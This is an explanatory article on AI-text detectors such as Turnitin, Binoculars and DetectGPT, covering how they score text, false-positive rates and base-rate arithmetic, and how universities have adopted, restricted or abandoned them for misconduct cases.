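# Institutional Reliance on AI-Text Detectors: Error Rates, Wrongful Accusations and Lessons for AI Oversight

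## How AI-text detectors work and what their error rates mean

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a text was produced by a language model rather than a person. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They can write a passable student essay in seconds. Detectors followed from January 2023, and universities, schools, publishers and online platforms began using their scores to decide whom to question and sometimes whom to punish. Some of the people they accused had written the work themselves. How far a score can be trusted depends on what the software measures and on what share of the texts submitted to the class or journal are AI-written.

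Many instructors first encountered an AI detector inside their plagiarism software, which can make the two tools seem more alike than they are. A plagiarism checker compares a submission with existing documents and displays matching passages beside their sources, so the instructor can read both and the student can dispute the match. A detector has no source to display, because AI-generated text usually doesn't exist anywhere else. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* gave the lack of a side-by-side comparison, which similarity reports offer, as one reason for withholding the tool in 2023. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, which advises against using detectors in assessment, also notes that nothing outside the statistical analysis can confirm a detector's score. Turnitin puts the similarity and AI scores in one report but computes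 them independently, and instructors can infer nothing about one from a high value of the other.

Detectors score a text by measuring how predictable it is, comparing its probabilities under one or more language models, or using a classifier trained on labelled examples. Unlike watermarking, in which the model puts a statistical pattern into its word choices, these methods don't need the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot.

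### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then mostly picks likely ones. Its output therefore tends to look predictable when another language model scores it. Perplexity puts a number on this. For a text of L tokens, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define its logarithm as the average negative log-probability of the tokens, each given those before it:

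$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 to the successive words "went to the beach" after "On Sunday we", the average negative natural log of those probabilities is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. That is about the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.8 equally likely words at each step. If "foundry" replaces "beach" and has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

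The simplest detectors flag a text when its perplexity is low. Similar detectors use the rank of each word in the model's list of guesses, or "burstiness", the variation in features such as sentence length. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers with answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B and found that the machine answers had systematically lower perplexity. Ranking texts by perplexity gave an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

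Perplexity depends on the subject as well as the author. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result had a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, because the two words rarely appear together. The words would have been unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector does not have the prompt. Predictable human writing, in turn, can be mistaken for machine text. Famous documents appear so often in training data that models predict them almost word for word, and *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) names the Declaration of Independence as a text on which perplexity methods fail.

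### Comparing probabilities without special training

Researchers tried to fix the flaws in perplexity as a measure by testing whether a text is more predictable than expected. These methods are called "zero-shot" because they don't need to be trained on examples of human and AI writing.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from a hypothesis about peaks. If a model has written a passage, they reasoned, small changes of wording should usually make it less probable under that model, while small changes to a human passage may move the probability either way. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later refinement, breaks the procedure into perturbing, scoring and comparing. A small auxiliary model makes up to 100 lightly reworded copies by blanking out two-word spans, until 15% of the words are gone, and filling the gaps. The suspected source model then computes the log-probability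 of the original x and of each of the k copies, and the detector takes the difference:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

DetectGPT compares the log probability a language model assigns to a passage with the average it assigns to slightly reworded copies. It divides the difference by a measure of the spread among the copies and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. On fake news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

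DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, but ChatGPT did not expose them. A detector must then use an open model instead, which weakens the signal, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes in its review of detection methods.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, was built for that situation and takes on the capybara problem directly. It uses two closely related open models. The first measures the log-perplexity of the text. The second makes its own next-token predictions at every position, and the first measures how surprising those predictions are, a quantity that the paper calls cross-perplexity. The score is a ratio:

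$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}}$$

An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Binoculars score, so most of its effect cancels. The score then mainly reflects how far the author's choices differ from those a machine would have made in the same place. Human texts average about 1, and the method flags anything under 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold, and was correctly flagged. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples while flagging 0.01% of human texts. It still had trouble with text that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts they tried were classed as machine-written. They accept this as expected behaviour, since Binoculars estimates whether a similar model could easily have produced the text, not who wrote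 it.

The approach is still in use. *SPADE* (2026) compares its detector with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, running both with newer model pairs. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity changes, since shuffling disturbs machine text more than human text. On RAID, a standard benchmark, Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human texts.

### Classifiers trained on labelled texts

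Most commercial detectors are classifiers. The developer collects texts known to be human-written, usually by taking only those older than ChatGPT, and has language models write counterparts on the same topics. Training then adjusts a neural network's internal weights until its score separates the two sets, without the developer specifying which features to use.

Emi and Spero, of the detector company Pangram Labs, describe training a classifier from a pool of about 28 million human-written documents. For a human essay, they would ask a model to give it a title and then write an essay with that title. This "mirror" has the same subject as the original, so the classifier cannot rely on subject to tell human from AI writing. Adding more pairs soon stopped helping because most were too easy. They therefore ran the partly trained classifier over the human pool, collected the documents it wrongly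 flagged, generated mirrors of those, and trained it again on these harder cases, which targets the errors that can lead to false accusations.

Turnitin's software converts the network's scores into a percentage for the whole document. According to a Turnitin (2024) white paper, the software slides a window of five to ten sentences across a submission, one sentence at a time, and the network gives each window a score between 0 and 1. A sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it. Sentences above a threshold count as AI-generated, and the software flags the document if they make up more than 20% of it. Turnitin revised the model again in October 2026, but the reported percentage is still the share of evaluated sentences above the threshold. A report of 60% therefore means that the software classed 60% of the evaluated sentences as AI-generated, but an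 instructor could easily misread it as a 60% chance that the student cheated.

A classifier learns whatever features distinguish human from AI text in its training data, and those features may not distinguish them in other texts. Baidya and colleagues trained five neural classifiers that reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like those in their training data, but all five did worse on a different kind of text. Classifiers can also become outdated. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a free classifier, trained on output from the 2019 model GPT-2, on text from four 2025 models, and it did worse than chance on news articles. In the same test, Pangram, whose makers retrain it as new models appear, made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

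The methods that achieve this performance also make individual results harder to explain. Turnitin acknowledges that its predictions come from a combination of many learned patterns and that it cannot always explain a single prediction in simple terms. An instructor who asks why a paragraph was highlighted may learn only that the network gave it a high score.

### Thresholds and the two error rates

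All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text is flagged. Jabarian and Imas write s for the score, with higher values meaning more machine-like, and τ for the threshold. The false positive rate is the probability that a human-written text scores τ or higher. The false negative rate is the probability that an AI-generated text scores below τ, and the detection rate is 100% minus the false negative rate. In a worked example from Turnitin's white paper, 40 of 100 documents are AI-generated and the detector flags 30 of those 40, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags 3 of the 60 human documents, a false positive rate of 5%.

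Raising a detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate but lets more AI text through, so choosing a threshold means judging which error is worse. Turnitin says it accepts missing some AI text to avoid wrongly flagging human writers. Its reports show an asterisk instead of a number for results between 1% and 19%, a range where it found more false positives. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches. This is sensible, but hard for a university to do on its own because the vendors Jabarian and Imas tested do not disclose their thresholds.

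A badly placed threshold can make a detector useless even if its scores help distinguish AI text from human text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) converted the output of 13 detectors to a common scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to each. Four predictability measures then flagged at least 99.8% of the human-written manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers of English. That error rate would make a detector unusable, but it reflects where 0.5 happened to fall on those scales as much as any weakness in the measures. Park and colleagues warn that the absolute rates depend on the threshold.

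For the same reason, a single accuracy figure is of little use to an institution. If humans wrote 99 of 100 essays, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. AUROC is similarly flawed because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no university would tolerate. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC was often unrelated to a detector's performance at false positive rates below 1%, where any detector used for accusations has to operate.

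To measure a false positive rate, a developer runs the detector on texts too old to be AI-generated. Turnitin used 719,877 student papers from before 2019 and reported that its second model flagged 0.51% of them, a low rate that still amounts to about 3,700 papers.

### What a flag is worth

An instructor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is the share of flagged essays that are AI-generated. The false positive rate alone does not answer this, because it measures the share of human-written essays that the detector flags. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted essays that are AI-generated.

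Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 10% of them AI-generated, and its detector has an 85% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 850 of the 1,000 AI-generated essays and 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so 90% of its 940 flags are correct. If only 2% of the essays are AI-generated, the same detector flags 170 of the 200 AI-generated essays and 98 of the 9,800 human essays, and the share of correct flags drops to 63%. A false positive rate of 5% has a similar effect at the original base rate, lowering the share to 65%.

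| AI-generated essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1% | 850 | 90 | 90% |
| 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 5% | 850 | 450 | 65% |

With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of correct flags is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). An institution rarely knows b, which surely differs between a take-home essay in a large introductory course and a supervised thesis. A flag on the take-home essay deserves more trust than the same flag on the thesis. Even in the favourable 90% case, the detector flags 90 people who wrote their own essays and misses 150 AI-generated essays.

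A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with the number of essays they submit. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40).

False flags on one student's essays are probably not independent. The same person writes all 40 essays, with the same vocabulary and sentence habits and often in the same discipline, and detectors respond to these features. The University of Kentucky's guidance says that writers who use common or unvaried phrasing may draw more flags, and so may genres that require stock wording, such as descriptions of methods. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from a tenth of the students, whose essays each have a 10% chance of a false flag, while everyone else's have none. Then only about 10% of students would ever face a false flag, instead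 of 33%, but a student in that tenth would have a 98.5% chance of at least one and should expect four. Four flags on one student look like strong corroboration to a disciplinary panel, but if errors cluster on particular writers, the detector may have made the same error four times.

### How detectors reached institutions in 2023

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) described a language model further trained on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, in the example of 10,000 essays with 10% AI-generated, it would flag 260 essays correctly and 810 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written.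 Everyday texts may have been easier than the challenge set, and OpenAI said that it had set the public version's threshold to keep false positives low. It also called the tool very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and warned against using it as the primary basis for a decision.

Turnitin had more reach and made larger claims. In February Turnitin (2023) announced a detector that in its laboratory identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing with fewer than 1 false positive in 100. On 4 April it switched the feature on inside products that universities already had. Turnitin (2023) said at launch that more than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators would have access with no additional steps. An email that the Elwood school district (2023) in New York passed on to its teachers said that existing customers would pay nothing extra during the preview, which ran to the end of the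 year. The University of Adelaide's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Preview* (2023) told staff that the detector's figure would appear automatically in their similarity reports and that students could not see it.

Most institutions, then, never had to decide to adopt a detector, but declining one took effort. Colorado State found that neither the university nor an instructor could turn the score off, and it joined other universities in asking Turnitin to put them on a "suppression list". The Australian National University let the feature run on every assignment submitted through Turnitin from 5 April, according to its *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin*. It disabled the feature on 1 January 2024.

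Turnitin told customers not to treat the percentage as the sole basis for action, but its publicity was less careful. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said in EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* that the company flagged text only when it was "98 percent sure" that AI had written it. As the essay arithmetic shows, no vendor can promise that certainty across all classes, because it changes with the base rate. The detection claim also soon became outdated. GPT-4 had come out three weeks before the launch, and in tests that Turnitin published in 2024, the launch model caught only 39.7% of GPT-4 documents.

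Turnitin's detector processed 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Instructors and administrators already reported false positives as their main worry, and Turnitin changed how it counted a document's opening and closing sentences, where it had seen more false positives. On 20 July, OpenAI withdrew its own classifier, citing a "low rate of accuracy" in a note added to the original announcement. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported at the time that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays.

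## Three views on what institutions should do with detectors

In August 2023, four months after Turnitin launched its detector, Vanderbilt University turned it off. The University of Melbourne kept it and wrote rules for its use. Other universities later concluded that whether to use a detector mattered little, because an essay written without supervision no longer showed what a student could do.

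Most institutions now take one of three positions: use a good detector as one piece of evidence, keep detectors out of misconduct decisions, or stop judging authorship from the finished text and redesign the assessment. These positions overlap, and Washington State University used the same memo to cancel its detector and urge instructors to redesign their assessments. Even the companies that sell detectors advise against punishing a student on a score alone, so the dispute is over whether a score can safely count as part of the evidence.

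### Using a detector as one piece of evidence

Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, argued against detectors for two years before she began using one. *A brief update* describes the student who changed her mind. He kept submitting essays that were clearly not his own, with document histories that showed him typing them. He may have retyped the text or used a program that imitates typing. He admitted using AI only when he realised that she would give him no credit and that, if he appealed, the college would run his writing through a detector. Mills liked him and didn't want to punish him, but she thought an A for an essay he hadn't written would do him no good.

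As her story suggests, AI use is easy to hide and hard to prove. It is also common. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* cites a 2023 survey in which 90% of college students reported using ChatGPT for assignments, although that figure includes uses their instructors allowed. When nobody enforces a ban, students who obey it spend days on an essay that may earn a lower mark than one a chatbot wrote in seconds, and their degree becomes weaker evidence of what they learned.

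Turning off the software doesn't stop instructors from suspecting students, and their suspicions can also be wrong. Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State, makes this point in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), the memo that ended the university's use of Turnitin's detector. Davis cites research in which even human experts wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI-generated, a higher rate than Turnitin's, and concludes that suspicion is not enough to find a student responsible. A supporter of detectors could argue from the same figure that, without the software, instructors may rely on their own judgment, which is less accurate and has a threshold no university can set.

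A detector's developer can set its threshold to keep false flags rare. In *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?*, Max Spero of Pangram Labs (2025) claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for Pangram, compared with the 1 in 200 that he says Turnitin advertises. On 150,000 human-written papers, those rates would produce 15 and 750 false flags, respectively. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that critics often blame Turnitin for the errors of poor free tools, and disputes the assumption that a high score automatically leads to an allegation.

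Supporters of this approach rely heavily on what happens after a flag. Turnitin warns against acting on the score alone. Its *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* describes the score as a starting point for conversation and leaves any finding of misconduct to the instructor. Melbourne is stricter and doesn't let staff even make an allegation without other evidence, such as invented references, a leftover "regenerate text" prompt or a marked difference from the student's earlier work. UW-Whitewater (2026), a University of Wisconsin campus, also requires several forms of evidence.

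Mills tells her students in the syllabus that she won't entirely trust the detector. If it flags an essay, she looks at the record of how the student wrote it and may ask to meet. A student who can discuss the essay, shows that record and denies using AI gets the benefit of the doubt, whatever the score. A student who can't discuss the essay has to rewrite it. Spero also recommends giving the benefit of the doubt after a first flag, even to a student who can't produce drafts or explain the work well. If the flags continue, he advises teachers to escalate, arguing that the odds of several mistakes are tiny. That advice is risky because false flags can cluster on one student.

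In autumn 2025 Turnitin flagged significantly more of Mills's students than before. She met with many of them and often ended up agreeing that the detector was wrong and apologising. In her anonymous survey at the end of the term, no student opposed detection, though she acknowledges that some may not have trusted the anonymity. A false flag in her class leads to an awkward meeting, which is much less serious than a misconduct charge, but this approach requires an instructor who expects errors and has time for the meetings. Mills wants independent testing of detectors to be compulsory, including after each update.

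Institutions are still adopting detectors on these terms. After a pilot with 13 workshops in spring 2026, Arcadia University in Pennsylvania announced that it would renew Turnitin's detector as "a starting point, not a final verdict" (Arcadia University, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, 2026). Sharkey (2026) writes in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* that, in her experience, colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the online system through which many students submit their work. She considers this excessive.

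### Keeping detectors out of misconduct decisions

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case against detectors. It argues that educational institutions should not use them at all, and that adding other evidence to a detector's score usually makes matters worse.

Bassett and colleagues first object that universities cannot verify a detector's results. Spam filters and medical tests also work with probabilities, but the recipient of an email can open it, and a doctor can order another test. Nobody can do the same for an essay written at home, so a university never learns how often its detector is wrong about its own students. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* raises the same objection. Developers do measure error rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but Bassett and colleagues doubt that those rates still hold,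 since students now read a great deal of AI text and may have absorbed its style. They don't measure this effect, but a university could test for it by running a detector on essays that current students wrote under supervision.

Their most important argument concerns the rule that a score must not be the only evidence. Suppose a detector flags an essay and the instructor, looking for confirmation, notices the word "delve" and tidy lists. A second detector also flags the essay, and the prose is better than in the student's last assignment. The instructor now seems to have four more pieces of evidence, but the detectors may have responded to the same vocabulary and structure that the instructor noticed, and the student may simply have improved. The instructor also looked for these signs because of the flag, and is likely to give less weight to anything that points the other way. Bassett and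 colleagues compare agreement among detectors to a diagnosis by a group of phrenologists, who would share a mistaken theory.

The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, warns that automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, can affect even people who know a tool's limits. It also warns that students whose work a detector flags face extra scrutiny, while AI-written essays it misses do not.

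Some evidence, such as a leftover chatbot prompt or an invented reference, doesn't depend on style, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Bassett and colleagues accept that invented references suggest AI use, but point out that submitting them is misconduct whether a person or an AI made them up. An instructor who finds one doesn't need the detector's score. Detectors may therefore be most useful for helping instructors decide where to look for evidence that is valid without the score.

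Bassett and colleagues also argue that detectors shift the burden of proof. The university formally has to prove misconduct, but in practice a student who faces a score feels compelled to answer it, with no source text or reasoning to dispute. Brewton-Parker Christian University, in Georgia, goes further and makes students responsible for proving that their work is original. Other institutions ask for drafts, which Bassett and colleagues consider unfair unless the assignment required students to keep them. Drafts are also weaker proof of honest work than they once were, because AI agents can now produce a convincing revision history.

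Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means that the student must more likely than not have broken the rules. Bassett and colleagues say that detector scores, stylistic signs, missing drafts and confessions under pressure can never meet this standard, even in combination. They reason that nobody knows the base rate, the share of papers that are AI-generated, so nobody can say how likely a flag is to be correct. Their conclusion goes too far, because a panel doesn't need the exact base rate. In their example, a detector catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A flag is then more likely right than wrong as long as more than 1.1% of papers are AI-generated, which is surely true of many take-home assignments.

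Their stronger argument is that the published error rates are averages, which may not apply to a particular student writing in a particular subject. Even when most flags are correct, the score doesn't show which ones are wrong.

Even a detector with no false positives could treat students unequally. Bassett and colleagues imagine one that checks 50 reports, correctly flags 23 and misses 11 others that AI wrote entirely. The university would then punish 23 students and give 11 a normal grade for the same conduct. The students it caught might just be worse at using AI or unable to afford better tools.

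Many texts are also partly human and partly AI-generated, and a correct score doesn't show whether the mixture broke a rule. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a publishing blog, describes a contributor whose report Pangram correctly scored as 9% AI-generated while misidentifying which parts came from AI. Palmer (2026) reports in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* that academics disagree about how much AI help is acceptable. An instructor who correctly concludes that a student used AI can therefore still be wrong to call it misconduct.

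### Universities that switched detection off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023 and explained why in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and at the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed at launch, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had given less than a day's notice and would not explain which patterns its tool looked for. It cited reports of bias against non-native English speakers and the privacy risks of using other companies' detectors.

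Vanderbilt told instructors who suspected AI use to look for invented facts and sources, talk to the student and compare the essay with the student's earlier writing. Bassett and colleagues reject such comparisons too, because students' writing changes as they learn and a suspicious reader will notice the changes. Switching off a detector removes one source of wrongful accusations, but an instructor's suspicion can still lead to others.

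Other American universities made the same choice that year. In *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*, Montclair State University cites Vanderbilt, Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin as precedents for its own decision in November. According to Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration*, the university consulted its faculty senate and honour council and let the feature expire in December because of uncertainty about its accuracy.

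Universities continued to drop detectors after the tools improved. Curtin University in Western Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detection on all its campuses from 1 January 2026. In *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), the university said the change was about "fostering trust and clarity" and making assessments secure and fair. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026), Mashabane heard from nine South African universities. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many stressed that a detector's result is not conclusive evidence of misconduct.

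Washington State cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism checker. In the memo to instructors, dated 11 February, Davis listed six other large research universities that had banned the detector's use in academic integrity cases, among them Berkeley, Indiana and the University of Washington. He then gave three further reasons:

- **False flags.** The university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. Davis calculated that a false positive rate of 1% would mean almost 1,485 wrongly flagged assessments.
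- **Harm to students.** Hearing boards reported growing distress and anger among students over accusations based on false positives. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the boards' cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result came with no other supporting evidence.
- **Hidden results.** Only instructors could see the score, so students had no chance to raise a problem before the instructor did.

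The estimate of 1,485 is rough. It assumes that every assessment was human-written, and would fall to about 1,340 if a tenth were AI-generated. Using the 0.51% false positive rate that Turnitin reported for its second model would lower it to about 760. Davis attributed a range of 1% to 2% to Turnitin, so the figure could also be as high as 2,970. These are all estimates of flags, which instructors can ignore, rather than of accusations.

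Washington State already prohibited using a detector as the sole support for a misconduct case, yet 33% of the AI cases that reached a hearing board failed because the instructor had offered no other evidence. Critics can fairly say that the rule did not stop instructors from bringing such cases, and supporters can fairly answer that the boards applied the rule and threw the cases out. The students still had to go through a hearing. A finding of "not responsible" means only that the evidence was insufficient, not that all of the students had written their own work.

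Many faculty members objected to the cancellation. Their objections appear in a faculty forum post, published with a response in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They complained that the university had acted mid-semester without consulting them, and that Davis had based much of the decision on a use the university already banned. Some instructors had used the detector as a prompt to compare a submission with earlier work or spend more time on other signs. Faculty members asked how the university had measured student distress and whether the reactions were representative. They also asked what would replace the tool, especially in online and writing-heavy courses, while the university was buying AI products and encouraging their use.

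In its response, the WSU Faculty Senate accepted the reasons for the timing, which followed from the subscription renewal date, but agreed that instructors should have had more warning. It said that faculty generally don't rely on detection software alone. That is compatible with the hearing boards' figure, because instructors who follow up a flag and find nothing probably never file a case. The Senate also conceded that instructors could use more tools for judging whether students use AI appropriately.

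A university that still trusts AI detection may cancel its Turnitin contract over the company's use of student work, and a more accurate detector would not address that objection. Arcadia reversed its renewal because Turnitin's new terms gave the company a permanent licence to use student papers in developing products, including AI products. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton declined to renew its contract over the use of students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies doing. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College London is phasing out a Turnitin submission and marking tool for a similar reason.

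### Changing the assessment instead

The University of New England in Australia turned off Turnitin's AI indicator on 18 February 2026 because its new assessment system didn't need one. Assessments are now either "learning tasks", in which students may use AI without restriction, or "assurance tasks", which they complete in controlled environments where the university doesn't rely on a detector to catch inappropriate use. Davis recommended a similar model from the University of Sydney to instructors at Washington State.

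This approach gives up on establishing authorship from a finished text. Markus Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that universities should now assess how students develop and defend their work, not only the finished essay. Bassett and colleagues similarly argue that no university can secure an unsupervised assessment. Curtin University tells its educators to assume, when designing assessments, that they can't reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised settings.

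England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, has moved in the same direction. In November 2026 it published research with Advance HE, a body that works to improve university teaching. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) presents the research, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach quotes its finding that students can complete many assessments "to a high standard using AI tools with limited engagement", sometimes in minutes. These are participants' views and don't measure how often students do so. *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the regulator now expects universities to make assessments secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI.

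A supervised task protects honest students from competitors who cheat and, unlike a detector, doesn't require anyone to infer from students' prose whether they cheated. It also doesn't need an update each time a company releases a new model.

But supervision has drawbacks and doesn't suit every kind of work. The University of Kentucky's CELT, which opposes detectors, says that direct observation is the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI. It also warns that observed tasks may not match the skills a course is meant to teach, and that adding checkpoints and drafts can overload students and instructors. A long research essay is hard to reproduce in an exam hall. The Washington State faculty pointed out that some programmes can't easily move to in-person assessment. Mills makes the same point about online courses without fixed class times, which make college possible for many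 working-class students and parents.

Redesign is even less help outside education. A journal editor can't ask an author to write a paper under supervision, and a platform can't hold an oral exam for everyone who posts a review. These institutions still have to decide what to do with a suspicious text, and so do universities that keep setting essays while they redesign their courses.

### Where the views part

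Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the most basic question is how often current detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. If Pangram's rate of 1 in 10,000 holds for the essays a university receives, Vanderbilt's estimate of 750 false flags falls to about 8, and objections based on the number of errors become much weaker. Bassett and colleagues would still object that a score can't be checked.

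A low average false-positive rate might also hide a much higher rate for some writers. Vanderbilt worried about non-native speakers of English, and Davis worried about both them and neurodivergent students. Even if a university could accept eight false flags spread at random, it could reasonably refuse to accept them if all eight fell on the same small group.

If students can defeat a detector by running their essays through a rewriting program, the detector will mainly catch the careless and do little to protect honest students from determined cheats. This smaller benefit weakens the case for accepting any false flags.

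The views also differ on whether human review corrects a detector's mistakes. Mills and Melbourne rely on a person to investigate before a student faces serious consequences. Bassett and colleagues predict that the investigator will confirm the detector's score. Washington State's hearing boards rejected cases that rested on a detector alone, but this does not show how they handled cases in which an instructor had added weak evidence to a mistaken flag.

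The last disagreement is moral and concerns how many false accusations are tolerable for the sake of catching real cheating. Under the balance of probabilities, a wrongful punishment and a missed offence count as equally bad, so a panel may act once guilt is more than 50% likely. If a university considers the wrongful punishment ten times worse, it should act only above about 91%. If a tenth of the papers are AI-generated, the flags in Bassett and colleagues' example are correct 90.9% of the time, almost exactly at that threshold. The answer also depends on what a flag leads to. Mills accepts errors that lead only to a conversation with her students, while Kentucky's teaching centre thinks that the constant presence of a detector harms students even if nobody accuses them.

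## How often detectors flag human writing

Every flag on a text from before ChatGPT is an error, but some of these texts make a better test than others. Developers train detectors on large collections of old human writing, which may include articles that have been on the web for years. A detector will probably do better on those articles than on essays it has never processed, so essays from a university's private files make a stricter test. The number of texts also matters, because good detectors rarely make this error. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts still has a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n texts produces no false flags, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 texts and 0.03% for 10,000.

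### Early tests and Turnitin's claims

For *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues wrote their own human samples. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English, at about undergraduate level, and another in a language such as Czech or Swedish, which they then machine-translated. None of these 18 texts had ever been online. The team added 36 ChatGPT documents, half of which they had edited or paraphrased, and ran all 54 through 14 detectors between March and May 2023.

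Turnitin did best, with 76% of the documents fully correct. Most of the errors across the 14 tools were failures to detect AI text, especially when it had been edited or paraphrased. On the human texts, the researchers counted any result that leaned towards AI as a false accusation, since they thought a typical instructor would act on it. Eight of the 14 tools made no false accusations. GPTZero made all three against untranslated English texts and flagged six of the nine translations, so it misjudged half of the human texts. The false accusation rate across all the tools averaged 2.4% for the untranslated texts and 11.1% for the translated ones. Content at Scale classified all the human writing correctly, but only because it labelled every document human, including all 36 from ChatGPT.

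Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human texts in this test. A sample of that size can reveal a bad detector, but it is too small to confirm Turnitin's claim that it wrongly flags less than 1% of human texts. The result is consistent with that claim, but also with a much higher rate, since a tool that wrongly flags 10% of human texts would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

Turnitin supported that claim with a far larger sample. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported a document false positive rate below 1% on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT. The figure covers only documents in which the software marked more than 20% of the text as AI. The company acknowledged that results in real-world use differed from those in its laboratory. It also raised the minimum text length from 150 to 300 words because the detector was more accurate on longer texts.

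Turnitin's customers also asked about individual sentences, and the company gave them a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. The name is misleading because Turnitin explained the number as the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written, whereas a false positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that are highlighted. Turnitin's figure therefore depends on how much AI text the documents contain, so a student who wrote every word of an essay can't read it as the chance that the software will highlight a given sentence. Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were right next to AI writing and only 10% were nowhere near any.

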